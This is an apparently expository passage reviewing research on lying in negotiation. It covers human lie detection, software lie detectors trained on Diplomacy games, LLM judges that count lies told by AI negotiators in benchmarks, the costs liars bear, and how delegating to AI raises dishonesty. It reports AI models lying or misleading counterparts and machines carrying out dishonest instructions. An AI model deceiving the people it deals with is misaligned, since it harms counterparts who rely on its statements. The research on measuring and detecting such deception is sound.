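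The definition of a lie matters here too. In Van Swol's chat experiment, people deceived each other equally often in chat and face to face, but there was some sign that they used more omissions face to face and more outright lies in chat.

### Whether written lies are easier to catch

Receivers in that experiment caught more lies in text chat than face to face, the opposite of what you would expect if faces and gestures gave liars away. The result fits the finding that a sender's manner made receivers suspicious without helping them identify lies.

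Bond and DePaulo's data support only the conclusion that people are no worse at detecting lies when they read. Judges who read transcripts detected lies better than those who watched silent video, and about as well as those who listened to recordings or watched video with sound. However, judges were less inclined to believe what they read than what they saw and heard.

People may have detected lies better in chat than from transcripts because senders in a chat choose their words for that medium, while a transcript records what someone said in person. If senders tell more outright lies in chat, receivers have a definite claim to doubt, such as a stated sum of money. A sender who never mentions the sum when speaking face to face gives them less to judge. But the summarized results don't show whether this explains the difference, and one experiment with small stakes is not enough to recommend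 that buyers negotiate by text.

Talking with a speaker doesn't make people better judges either. Bond and DePaulo found that they were not significantly more accurate than onlookers. A friend sent to watch the seller is unlikely to help a buyer much, but the buyer would probably do no better by talking to her himself.

### How talking helps people reach a deal

Even if people can't spot lies, they may reach more deals when they trust each other. The clearest evidence comes from games in which a buyer and seller each know only their own reservation price. Each secretly writes down an offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise they get nothing.

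Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In the best-known theoretical solution, the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium, neither side reveals its true limit. A seller with limit c and a buyer with limit v write down

seller's offer = ⅔c + $25

buyer's offer = ⅔v + $8.33

A seller who would take $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who would pay $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, although a deal would have created $20 of surplus. With these rules, buyers and sellers trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. They miss 44% of the trades that would benefit both sides and lose about 16% of the total possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that every equilibrium in this setting wastes some of the surplus.

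Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that people who can talk first do better than this, especially when they talk face to face. Pairs used the conversation to settle on a single price that reflected both of their limits, instead of each shading an offer separately. In the example, they might agree to both write down $50.

Once the buyer and seller have agreed on $50, neither gains by breaking the agreement. If the buyer writes $50, the seller loses the deal by writing $55 and gets a lower price by writing $45. So the buyer can rely on what the seller says about the price without being good at detecting lies, as long as $50 suits them both.

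The buyer still has to worry about what the seller says before they agree. If her minimum is $40 but she claims it is $56, and he believes her, they might settle on $58, leaving him $2 of the $20 surplus. If he distrusts her and refuses to go above $50, they may not trade at all, and this can happen even when she is telling the truth.

McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman's *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* studied how such conversations work, using a similar game in which players talked face to face, exchanged written messages or did not communicate before making offers. It focused on how one side reveals something and the other responds in kind. A seller who says she needs at least $40 takes a risk, because the buyer could offer $41. If he replies that he can pay up to $60, they can easily find a price.

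An earlier study by Valley, Moag and Bazerman (1998) compared bargaining face to face, by telephone and in writing. Van Zant and Kray cite it as further evidence that people are more honest in person. The study also found more impasses when negotiators expected dishonesty, especially if they didn't meet in person. Negotiating in writing can therefore cost both sides money even if it makes lies no harder to catch, because honest negotiators have more trouble convincing each other of their honesty.

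Meeting the used-car seller in person may make her less likely to lie and make a deal easier to reach, but the buyer will learn very little from her face about whether her description of the engine is true.

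## Whether software can detect lies in negotiation text

Two kinds of software look for lies in negotiation transcripts. A detector has only the messages and any public facts available to the listener, so it must guess whether a statement is false. A judge also receives the speaker's private information and checks each statement against it. Suppose a used-car seller writes, "I can't go below $7,500." A detector can only look for suspicious wording or a suspicious offer, but a judge that has her instructions can compare the claim with her real minimum of $6,000.

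Researchers write the seller's instructions, so they can use a judge that relies on those instructions to identify lies. A buyer doesn't have the instructions and would need a detector that works without them. A judge's good results are therefore no evidence that software could protect the buyer.

### Counting words

The simplest detectors count words. Van Swol's group tried this on what 102 senders said in one of its ultimatum games. Senders who lied used a higher percentage of third-person pronouns, numbers and swear words than the others. They also generally used more words, which the researchers called the Pinocchio effect, while senders who deceived by omission used fewer.

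Time's *3 Dead Simple Ways to Catch a Liar in the Act* turned this research into advice for people dealing with salesmen, but the evidence is too weak to support it. The findings about liars' wording come from only 7 of the 102 senders; 69 others were honest and 26 deceived by omission. Senders also swore more when their partner was suspicious, and honest senders with suspicious partners used about as many words as liars, so a buyer's distrust could make an honest seller sound like a liar.

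The same group found different cues in later experiments. In one, people who deceived by omission used more words than honest people, the reverse of the earlier result. In another, most differences in wording were not statistically significant, although liars used more negations, such as "not".

Research outside bargaining is a little more encouraging. Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008), in *On Lying and Being Lied To*, found that liars wrote more and referred to themselves less in 242 text-chat transcripts. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, a meta-analysis of 79 cues from 44 studies, found that liars showed more signs of mental effort, expressed more negative emotion and distanced themselves more from events. But the overall effect was small. If liars used more negative words than honest people by a fifth of a standard deviation, the conventional size of a small effect, a randomly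 chosen liar would use more of them than a randomly chosen honest person only about 56% of the time.

### Lies that players labelled themselves

To train a better detector, researchers need many messages that they know to be true or false. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) collected such messages from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European country and try to capture territory. They make deals in private conversations, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. For the study, players recorded whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they believed each message they received.

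*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 842 lies (4.9%) among 17,289 messages from 12 games. About a third of the lies were about moves on the board, and the rest included false excuses and pretended loyalty.

When lies are this rare, accuracy is a poor measure. A program that called every message honest would be 95% accurate and catch nothing. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of flagged messages that really are lies, and recall, the share of lies that the program flags. The F1 score combines them:

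F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the messages contain 50 lies, and a program flags 100 messages, 20 of them correctly. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 40% and its F1 score is 0.27. The F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low. If 5% of messages were lies, a program that flagged every message would have a recall of 100% but an F1 score of only about 0.10.

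Peskov and colleagues built a model that predicts lies from the message, the earlier conversation, and the balance of power between the two players. They reported that it did this nearly as well as the human players, but people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies.

The players' labels are also imperfect. In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Germany asks France to keep Burgundy clear. France agrees and labels the reply as true, then moves into Burgundy. The player may have meant the message when he sent it and later changed his mind, or he may have mislabelled a lie. A detector that flagged the message as a lie would be marked wrong in either case.

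*PU-Lie* (2025), a newer detector trained on the same games, allows for some of this uncertainty by treating messages not marked as lies as a mix of true and false ones, rather than as all true. It was the best of the seven models in that comparison.

### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues examined how a proposal would affect each player as well as how it was worded. They used Cicero, an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate how good a position is for each side.

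Suppose Austria asks Italy to make a certain move and promises to help. The table gives invented values for the possible results.

| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria betrays Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Italy follows the proposal | Italy 8 | Italy 2, Austria 9 |
| Italy sticks to its own plan | Italy 5 | Austria 6 |

The detector calculates three quantities from such values:

- The bait is what Italy would gain by following the proposal if Austria kept its word: 8 − 5 = 3.
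- The switch is what Italy would lose if it followed the proposal and Austria betrayed it: 8 − 2 = 6.
- The edge is what a treacherous Austria would gain by persuading Italy to follow: 9 − 6 = 3.

When all three values are high, the offer is attractive but would hurt Italy and help Austria if it were false. A neural network then uses these values and the text of the message to determine whether the message should be flagged.

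Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. They compared it with Peskov and colleagues' model and with Llama 3.1, a small language model. In one test they prompted Llama to label each message as deceptive or not, and in another to compare the moves a player promised with those Cicero expected.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked directly | 55% | 10% | 0.16 |
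| Llama, comparing moves | 7% | 15% | 0.09 |
| Peskov and colleagues' model | 17% | 26% | 0.21 |
| Bait, switch and edge | 24% | 95% | 0.38 |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 30% | 96% | 0.46 |

(For Peskov and colleagues' model, the article's text gives a precision of 10% instead of 26%.)

When asked directly, Llama flagged 455 messages, 412 of which were honest. It did hardly better than a program that flagged everything, which would have scored 0.15 on these messages. Many of its mistakes came from treating any difference between a player's proposal and Cicero's prediction as a sign of deceit, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. This Llama model had 8 billion parameters, so much larger models might do better.

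The new detector flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. The other was a proposal from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. But the detector missed 61 of the 80 lies, even though Wongkamjan and colleagues had tried to maximise recall. Of the missed lies, 41 contained no explicit proposal for the software to evaluate.

They then ran the detector on a larger collection of games with both people and Cicero as players. These messages had no labels, so reviewers compared what players had promised in the flagged messages with the moves they actually made. The detector's precision fell to 73%, meaning about one flag in four was wrong. This is still much better than Llama's 28% when it compared moves. The reviewers checked only flagged messages, so the test could not show how many lies the detector missed.

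The same method would be hard to use in a car sale. Diplomacy players can all see the board, so their plans are the main thing they can hide. A car seller may be hiding a faulty transmission, and software with no information about the fault can't work out what the car is worth. The method could at most help judge promises, such as an offer of free repairs that would cost the seller more than she earns from the sale.

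### When one message in twenty is a lie

Even a detector that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of 10,000 messages are lies, about the same share as in the Diplomacy games. There are then 500 lies and 9,500 honest messages. The first three detectors in the table are hypothetical, and the last two have the error rates that Wongkamjan and colleagues found in their first test.

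| Detector | Lies flagged | Honest messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of lies, flags 20% of honest messages | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Catches 80% of lies, flags 5% of honest messages | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| Catches 80% of lies, flags 1% of honest messages | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| Llama, asked directly | 269 | 4,254 | 6% |
| Bait, switch and edge | 119 | 10 | 92% |

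If q is the share of messages that are lies, L the share of lies the detector catches and T the share of honest messages it leaves alone, then

precision = qL / (qL + (1 − q)(1 − T))

If half of all messages were lies, as is usual in laboratory tests, about 80% of the first detector's flags would be correct. When 5% of messages are lies, about five in six of its flags are wrong. Catching every lie would raise the share of correct flags only from 17% to 21%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because there are 19 honest messages for every lie.

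The 92% in the last row is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm among 920 honest messages. The true rate of false alarms could plausibly be about six times as high, in which case only about two thirds of the flags would be correct, close to the result from the larger collection of games.

The harm from false alarms depends on how people respond to them. Wongkamjan and colleagues want flags to make users stop and question a proposal. If a false alarm only prompts the car buyer to ask another question about the engine, he loses a minute, and the question may be worth asking anyway. If he walks away whenever he sees a flag, and the detector is usually wrong, he will miss good deals with honest sellers.

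### How well judges agree with people

An LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts, has an easier task because it can look up the speaker's private information. It still has to decide which statements are factual claims and which of those are false enough to count as lies. Two 2026 benchmarks tested how well their judges did this.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had AI models negotiate business-school cases and used a judge to count each side's lies. The judge received both sides' instructions and a definition of a lie. Inventing a boss's orders, misstating one's BATNA and stating a false rule all counted. Vague remarks such as "budget is tight" and mistakes in calculating what a deal was worth to oneself did not. The definition covers only false statements, so it excludes paltering and silence.

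Eight language models judged the same transcripts and agreed only weakly. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.33. Two people then counted the lies in 96 transcripts, and the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-5 because its counts best matched the average of the two people's counts, with a correlation of 0.755. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correlation, at 0.21.

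The two human annotators' counts correlated at 0.64. A third person who agreed with each of them as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.71 with their average, so GPT-5 did roughly as well as another human annotator would. Its score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked it as the best of eight judges using the same 96 transcripts. GPT-5 and the annotators could also have matching counts without flagging the same sentences.

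The other benchmark, by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, scores honesty from 0 to 4 instead of counting lies. An outright lie gets 0, a misleading but technically true statement gets 1, and withholding information without lying gets 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the main judge, and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 also scored every trial.

The two judges ranked the 16 experiments by average honesty in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. But averaging over many negotiations largely cancels out the judges' disagreements about individual cases. In individual trials, they gave exactly the same honesty score to sellers 76% of the time and to buyers 70% of the time. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

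Their main disagreement was over where misleading ends and lying begins. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had three judges score the same 640 trials, adding Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic. These are the shares of sellers' honesty scores that each judge put at 0:

| Judge | Scored as outright lies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% |

Changing the judge could therefore make the reported share of sellers who lied eight times as high. It's hard to decide what counts as a lie in ordinary bargaining too. A seller whose limit is $1.29 misleads the buyer if she calls $1.95 "a fair price", but she hasn't said anything clearly false, as she would if she claimed she couldn't go below $1.95.

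One of the researchers also scored 20 of the trials without seeing the judges' scores. The researcher's scores exactly matched Claude Fable 5's 56% of the time, GLM 5.2's 44% of the time, and those of GPT-5.2, the main judge, only 27% of the time. Agreement on typical trials is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately included 15 trials on which the judges disagreed. The researcher was stricter than all three judges. With one annotator, who was also an author, the test is too small to establish which judge applies the right standard.

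Judges might also favour models from their own company. Claude Fable 5 rated GPT-5.2's honesty as a seller about 0.3 points lower than GPT-5.2 rated its own. But Zhu and colleagues found that GPT judges counted about six more lies per 100 messages from GPT models than other judges did, while Grok and Claude judges were more lenient towards their own families. None of the 13 models moved more than two places in the honesty ranking when the scores that judges gave their own families were left out.

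These judges are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how often each one lies. If a judge finds that one model lies much more than another, a second judge will probably agree, but it may differ considerably on how often either model lies.

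## What lying costs the liar

People miss about half of the lies they hear, and software misses many too, so a negotiator who lies has a good chance of getting away with it. If the other side finds out, it may refuse her next offer, pay to punish her or stop believing her promises. Researchers have measured all three reactions in games played for money. Even when nobody discovers the lie, negotiators often feel guilty and become less keen to deal with the same person again.

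### Refusing an exposed liar's offer

In the ultimatum games of Boles and colleagues, players thought the experiment was over after two rounds. At that point the experimenters told some responders how much money the proposer had really had to divide, and told some proposers the responder's outside option. They then announced that there was time for two more rounds with the same partner, which gave players who had discovered a lie a chance to retaliate.

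Proposers and responders deceived each other about equally often over the four rounds, proposers on 60 of 440 occasions (13.6%) and responders on 61 (13.9%). But 48 of the proposers' 60 deceptions were outright lies, compared with 23 of the responders' 61. Proposers had more room to lie. A proposer with $47 could claim to have only $20, while a responder could not plausibly claim an outside option above $8, because everyone knew that was the maximum.

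In the third round, proposers had $25 to divide. The table covers pairs in which the responder had not known the sums when they played.

| Proposer in rounds 1 and 2 | Responder then learned the real sums | Pairs | Average offer in round 3 | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Yes | 11 | 50% | 36% |
| Honest | Yes | 30 | 47% | 77% |
| Deceptive | No | 14 | 45% | 79% |
| Honest | No | 19 | 45% | 82% |

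Exposed liars made the most generous offers in the table, yet responders refused 7 of the 11. Low offers can't explain the refusals, so the responders were probably punishing the earlier lie. But there were only eleven pairs, and the test for a combined effect of lying and exposure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Punishing a liar cost the responder money. A responder who refused half of the $25 gave up $12.50 and got her outside option of $5. Responders who had discovered a lie averaged $6.45 in that round, while those who had believed one without finding out averaged $11.05. Refusing didn't bring in more money later either. Responders who refused in round 3 averaged $5.85 in round 4, compared with $6.12 for those who accepted.

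The liars lost even more. An exposed liar who offered half of the money had a 36% chance of acceptance, and so could expect about $4.50 from the third round. An honest proposer whose responder had also learned the real sums could expect about $10, so exposure cost the liar roughly $5.50 in that round.

It's harder to say what the lies had gained. With $47 to divide, proposers offered about $3 less to responders who didn't know the sum than to those who did. But that difference includes offers from proposers who took advantage of the responder's ignorance without lying.

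### Why exposure hardly changed the liars

Boles and colleagues expected exposed liars to make amends by apologising or improving their offers. Exposed liars apologised only five times in the last two rounds, and other liars apologised twice. Exposed liars raised their offers by 20% between the second and third rounds, compared with 10% for liars whose partners never found out, but the difference was not statistically significant.

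This is surprising, since exposed liars had an obvious reason to win their partners back. They may not have realised how angry their partners were. Responders who had discovered a lie expressed doubts in about 20% of their third-round messages, no more often than those who hadn't, and showed their displeasure by refusing the offer, when it was too late for the proposer to improve it. Proposers who offered half the money might also have thought this was enough to make amends, particularly since refusing it would cost the responder $7.50.

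The sample may also have been too small to show a change. It included only about 25 liars, and the exposed ones raised their offers by twice as much as the others. The results are weak evidence that exposure has no effect on liars, though they show that it didn't lead to the widespread apologies the researchers had predicted.

Instances of deception fell from 79 in the first two rounds to 42 in the last two, but this count covers all the pairs, including those in which no deception was discovered. The last two sums of money were also smaller, so proposers had less to gain by lying.

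Players who had faced a deceptive partner were less willing to deal with that person again. Responders rated their willingness at 4.9 out of 9 after a deceptive proposer and 6.1 after an honest one. Proposers rated theirs at 5.4 after a deceptive responder and 6.8 after an honest one. These averages include players who never learned the truth, so a liar may lose some goodwill through suspicion alone. But deceptive players may also have been unpleasant for other reasons, such as making more threats.

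In *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, a later study by the same team, Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) found that lies and empty threats influenced offers and responses in both the short and the long term. Participants played ultimatum games in which both sides had private information and lies could come to light.

### Paying to punish a stranger

A responder who refuses a liar's offer may want revenge or may hope for a better offer next time. Brandts and Charness (2003), in *Truth or Consequences: An Experiment*, removed the second motive by never pairing the same two people twice. They recruited 212 people at the University of California, Berkeley.

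A sender first told a receiver whether he planned to make a fair or a selfish choice, though nothing bound him to do so. The two players then chose at the same time. If the receiver stayed out, each got $3. If she joined in, the sender's choice determined the payments:

- After a fair choice, the sender got $9 and the receiver $13.50. She could then give him $1.50 for each of two points, or $3 in all, as a reward.
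- After a selfish choice, the sender got $18 and the receiver $4.50. She could then give up $1.50 to reduce his earnings by $15, leaving each of them with $3.

When the sender chose selfishly, the receiver had the same options whether he had warned her or falsely promised to be fair. A receiver who cared only about money would never punish him, and one who cared only about unequal payments might punish him, but equally often in both cases.

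In some sessions, receivers decided in advance how they would respond to each choice the sender could make. In others, they responded after learning what the sender had done.

| When receivers decided | Punished a selfish choice after a truthful warning | Punished a selfish choice after a false promise |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 5 of 40 (12%) | 19 of 69 (28%) |
| After learning the choice | 6 of 22 (27%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

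A false promise roughly doubled the rate of punishment in both versions. The samples are small, but the difference is statistically significant when the two versions are combined (p = 0.04). Receivers also punished more when reacting to a real choice than when planning for a possible one. Brandts and Charness suggest that an actual betrayal provokes a stronger emotional response.

Liars were more forgiving of other liars. Each participant played once as sender and once as receiver. Of those who lied as senders, 11% punished a lie as receivers, compared with 41% of those who had not lied. A dishonest negotiator may therefore face less retaliation from someone who uses the same tactics.

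Selfish senders who lied earned less on average than those who gave a truthful warning, by $2.25 when receivers decided in advance and by about $3.50 when they responded to the actual choice. But the lie brought these senders almost no benefit, because more than 90% of receivers joined in regardless of the message. The experiment therefore measures what a lie can cost, but it can't show whether a more useful lie would have been worth it.

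The experiment also made punishment unusually attractive. The receiver always learned what the sender had done, and could take away $15 for $1.50. Brandts and Charness point out that people would punish less often if lies were seldom discovered, and probably also if punishment were less cost-effective. But retaliation also occurs in more complex settings. They cite a 1999 study in which 36 of 66 people playing union negotiators punished deceptive city negotiators after learning of the deception.

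Liars may also miss out on rewards. Between 17% and 23% of receivers rewarded a fair choice, even though this left them with less money than the sender. They seem to have been rewarding fairness, since they were no more likely to reward the sender when the message had been truthful.

In *Punishing deception and rewarding honesty*, Wang (2007) argued that people may reward honesty more than they punish deception. Economists had come to assume the opposite, partly because of experiments that compared good and bad acts of unequal size. Wang found that negative emotions led people to punish, while trust made them feel obliged to return a favour. An angry buyer might therefore punish a dishonest seller once, while a trusting buyer might keep buying from an honest one.

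### Rebuilding trust after false promises

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied how long distrust lasts. They had 262 participants play seven rounds of a trust game, each paired with one unseen partner throughout. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If she passed it, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

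The partner was fictitious, so the researchers could make him behave the same way towards everyone. He returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned his decision each time, even if they had kept their money.

Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a note promising to return $12, and the other half received no promise. The promises were false, and everyone saw the same selfish behaviour. Before the third round, the partner sent a new promise, an apology, both or neither. The new promise was to return $9 in every round from then on.

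The table shows how often participants passed the money over the next four rounds. The percentages are calculated from the average earnings the article reports.

| Message before round 3 | Passed the money, no earlier false promises | Passed the money after two false promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| New promise | 86% | 47% |
| Apology and new promise | 79% | 50% |

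The false promises reduced later trust whatever message followed. Among participants who received no message before round 3, those who had seen only selfish behavior were as distrustful in that round as those who had also received false promises. As the partner began to behave well, the first group came to trust him again, but the deceived group did so more slowly. The estimated gap between them was 15 percentage points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6.

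In round 3, a new promise raised the share of participants who passed the money by 58 percentage points if their partner had not broken a promise before, but by only about 7 points if he had already made two false ones. The 58-point effect shrank to 7 points by round 6, because participants could by then judge the partner by his behaviour. A liar therefore loses a quick way of restoring trust.

The apology made no clear difference to how often participants passed the money. The partner admitted he had "really screwed up" and said he was sorry, but offered no explanation or compensation. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a fuller apology, or one that specifically mentioned the lies, might have worked better. They collected the data for the two apology-only groups at a different time from the rest. Among participants who had received no false promises, the apology-only group was already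 less trusting before the apology, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Other studies have found that apologies help. *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* (2019) describes trust games in which people who received an apology after a betrayal were more likely to trust their partner again. *Spontaneous vs. Strategic Guilt* (2025) describes another trust game, in which a group's expression of guilt made victims more willing to cooperate and forgive. The 2006 result applies to one short written apology, so it doesn't show that apologies are useless.

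### Whether trust ever recovers fully

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. This goes further than their data, which cover only a few rounds of good behaviour. They fitted a curve to the results and extended it beyond those rounds. When no message was sent before round 3, the curve levels off at 89% of participants passing the money if there were no false promises, and 52% if there were. The 37-point gap has a standard error of 17, so the true long-run difference could be very small or nearly twice as large.

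Participants who received false promises had also lost more money. About 67% of them passed the $6 in the first two rounds, compared with 46% of the others, and each time they got nothing back. They may have been reacting partly to the larger loss. But people who passed the money early also tended to be more trusting later, so the loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In one respect, the experiment made it easier to regain trust than it often is in real life. Participants kept seeing the partner's good behaviour even after they had stopped giving him money. A buyer who refuses to return to a dishonest car dealer won't find out if the dealer has become honest.

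The researchers also calculated what a real partner would have earned. The figures below are averages across the messages, and the last row comes from the extended curve.

| Partner's earnings per round | No false promises | False promises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | $8.53 | $12.10 | +$3.57 |
| Rounds 3 to 6 | $6.48 | $3.95 | −$2.53 |
| Long run | $8.01 | $5.49 | −$2.52 |

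The false promises would have gained the partner about $7 over two rounds and lost him about $10 over the next four, so he would have profited only if the game had ended soon after the lies. These figures are for a partner who behaved well from the third round on. One who kept returning nothing would presumably have lost more trust, but would also have kept all the money people still passed to him.

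### Lies that nobody discovers

A liar who avoids exposure keeps the gain and faces no retaliation, but may still feel guilty. In *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?*, Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray (2022) found that negotiators who lied felt more guilt than delight. Earlier researchers had found "duping delight", or enjoyment at having fooled someone, in people who cheated on tasks they did alone.

In their first study, 491 pairs negotiated online over a used computer with a faulty graphics card, which would cost $1,000 to replace. In about half the pairs, only the seller knew about the fault. In the others, the buyer had already noticed it. Of the 246 sellers who could hide the fault, 181 (74%) did so by lying or keeping quiet. The researchers had assured these sellers that the buyer would never learn the truth from the experiment.

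The second study used the same computer sale with 228 pairs recruited at two universities, and offered sellers a chance to win $500. Of the 117 sellers who could deceive the buyer, 90 (77%) did. Each pair then negotiated over a laptop by video, with no opportunity to deceive. Afterward, the sellers chose whether to keep their partner or get a new one for a third negotiation.

The other two studies used the property exercise described earlier, in which a buyer's agent has to hide a plan for a hotel. In one, 106 pairs of MBA students negotiated face to face, and the agents decided how far to mislead the seller. In the other, 528 pairs negotiated online, and the researchers told some agents to reveal the hotel and others to conceal it.

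Deceivers got better deals in all four studies, but were less satisfied with the negotiation. The table reports effect sizes as partial eta squared. This is the share of the remaining variation that deception explains after accounting for other factors, such as whether the pair reached a deal. A value of 0.04 means 4%.

| Study and measure | Deceivers | Comparison group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
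| Online computer sale, satisfaction (1–7) | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.07 |
| University computer sale, satisfaction (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| Later laptop sale to the same buyer, satisfaction (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.05 |
| Online property sale, satisfaction (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.04 |
| Online property sale, guilt (1–7) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.08 |

Among the MBA students, agents who were more dishonest were also less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.21. Deception had a larger effect on guilt in the two computer sales (effect sizes of 0.19 and 0.12), and it did not make sellers feel better in either one. In the online sale, guilt was stronger when sellers could earn up to $12.50 than when they could earn up to $1, so a larger reward didn't seem to make deception easier to excuse.

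Deceivers were also less likely to choose the same partner again. In the university study, 68% did so, compared with 77% of sellers who had nothing to hide, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the larger property study, 64% of agents told to conceal the hotel did so, compared with 72% of those told to reveal it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015).

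Sellers who had lied in the first negotiation were less satisfied with the second, even though their guilt had faded by the end of it. They were no more nervous than other sellers, so fear of exposure probably doesn't explain this. They earned no less in the second negotiation, but they lost some enjoyment and perhaps a useful relationship, which a study of profits alone would miss.

### How much the guilt results prove

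These effects are small. Deceivers' satisfaction was only 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale, and about two thirds of them still chose the same partner. Agents told to conceal the hotel rated their guilt at 2.6 out of 7, well below the midpoint. Most people who get away with a lie in a negotiation probably feel somewhat uncomfortable rather than deeply ashamed.

The first three studies also let people choose whether to deceive. In the computer sales, Van Zant and colleagues compared sellers who hid the fault with all the sellers whose buyers already knew about it. The two groups may have differed in character, and they also had different conversations. If people who feel little guilt are more likely to lie, the results understate how bad an average person would feel about lying. But the researchers found no sign that empathy, self-control or moral identity changed the effect.

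The study that assigned agents to honesty or concealment is better evidence of cause and effect, but the two groups' instructions differed in more than whether to reveal the planned hotel. Agents told to reveal it also read that hiding it would break disclosure rules and could lead to fines, while those told to conceal it read that revealing it would probably raise the price. Agents could also conceal the plan by refusing to discuss it, so not everyone in the second group had to lie.

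Finally, the MBA students knew that their instructor would discuss the exercise with the whole class afterwards, so they may have worried about what their classmates would think. The result held after the researchers allowed for fear of retaliation, but this analysis included only 41 students.

### A break-even rule

A purely selfish negotiator would decide whether to lie by comparing the immediate gain with the expected loss from later deals. The following rule is an illustration, not a finding from these experiments.

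Let g be what the lie gains now and q the chance that the other side discovers it. If it does, the liar loses an amount c in every later deal with that person. Later deals usually matter less, because they are further away and may never happen. So let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next deal, δ² the weight for the one after that, and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1 − δ), so the lie pays only if

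g > q × c × δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose the lie gains $10, has a 30% chance of exposure, and would cost $4 in each later deal if exposed.

| Weight on each next deal (δ) | Sum of the weights | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.3 × $4 × 9 = $10.80 | The lie loses money |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.3 × $4 × 4 = $4.80 | The lie pays |

If δ is the chance of another deal after each one, a δ of 0.9 means an average of nine more deals, and 0.8 means four. A lie that is profitable with an occasional customer can therefore be unprofitable with a regular one.

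The result depends heavily on how long the distrust lasts. If the other side gradually forgives the liar, the loss might halve with each later deal ($4, then $2, then $1). With δ at 0.9, the expected cost would then fall from $10.80 to about $2, making the lie profitable. The rule assumes a permanent loss, which fits the long-run estimate by Schweitzer and colleagues, but that estimate is uncertain.

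The chance of exposure, q, depends on the lie. It is close to zero for a bluff about a minimum price but much higher for a lie about a failing transmission. The rule also leaves out legal damages and the business a liar loses when other people hear about the lie, both of which would make lying less profitable.

Guilt is different because the liar feels it whether or not anyone finds out. One could subtract it from g, but Van Zant and colleagues measured it on a rating scale, which doesn't convert into dollars. A private seller who expects never to see the buyer again has a δ close to zero, so legal risk and guilt may be all that deters her from hiding the fault. A dealer who sells a taxi company ten cars a year could lose far more in later sales than she gained from the lie.

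## What changes when people hand the negotiation to a machine

A car seller who personally tells a buyer that a failing transmission is fine may feel guilty about lying. If software negotiates for her, she becomes a principal, the person an agent negotiates for. She can tell the agent to "get the best price you can." If it then assures the buyer that the car runs perfectly, she can tell herself that she never asked it to lie.

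Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that delegation makes dishonesty morally easier for both the principal and the agent. The principal avoids seeing herself as a liar, especially if her instructions are vague. A human agent may refuse a dishonest request on principle, as half of the lawyers in Hinshaw and Alberts's survey did, but software lacks this restraint unless its developers build in safeguards.

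### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis and colleagues tested this argument in 13 experiments, none of which involved a negotiation. In the first, 597 participants privately watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine report them. One group that used the machine wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it lands on 2, report 6". A second group chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

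| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | About 75% |
| By choosing its training data | About 50% |
| By setting its goal | 12% to 16% |

The range in the last row comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, an account of the same research. It covers the first experiment and a second one, in which about half of the 801 participants chose to delegate. Those who did were about as dishonest as people who had no choice.

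People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out how. Vagueness can't fully explain the cheating, though, because people who wrote rules for the machine had to state exactly which false number to report and still cheated more than those who reported the die rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule feels less like lying than making a false report.

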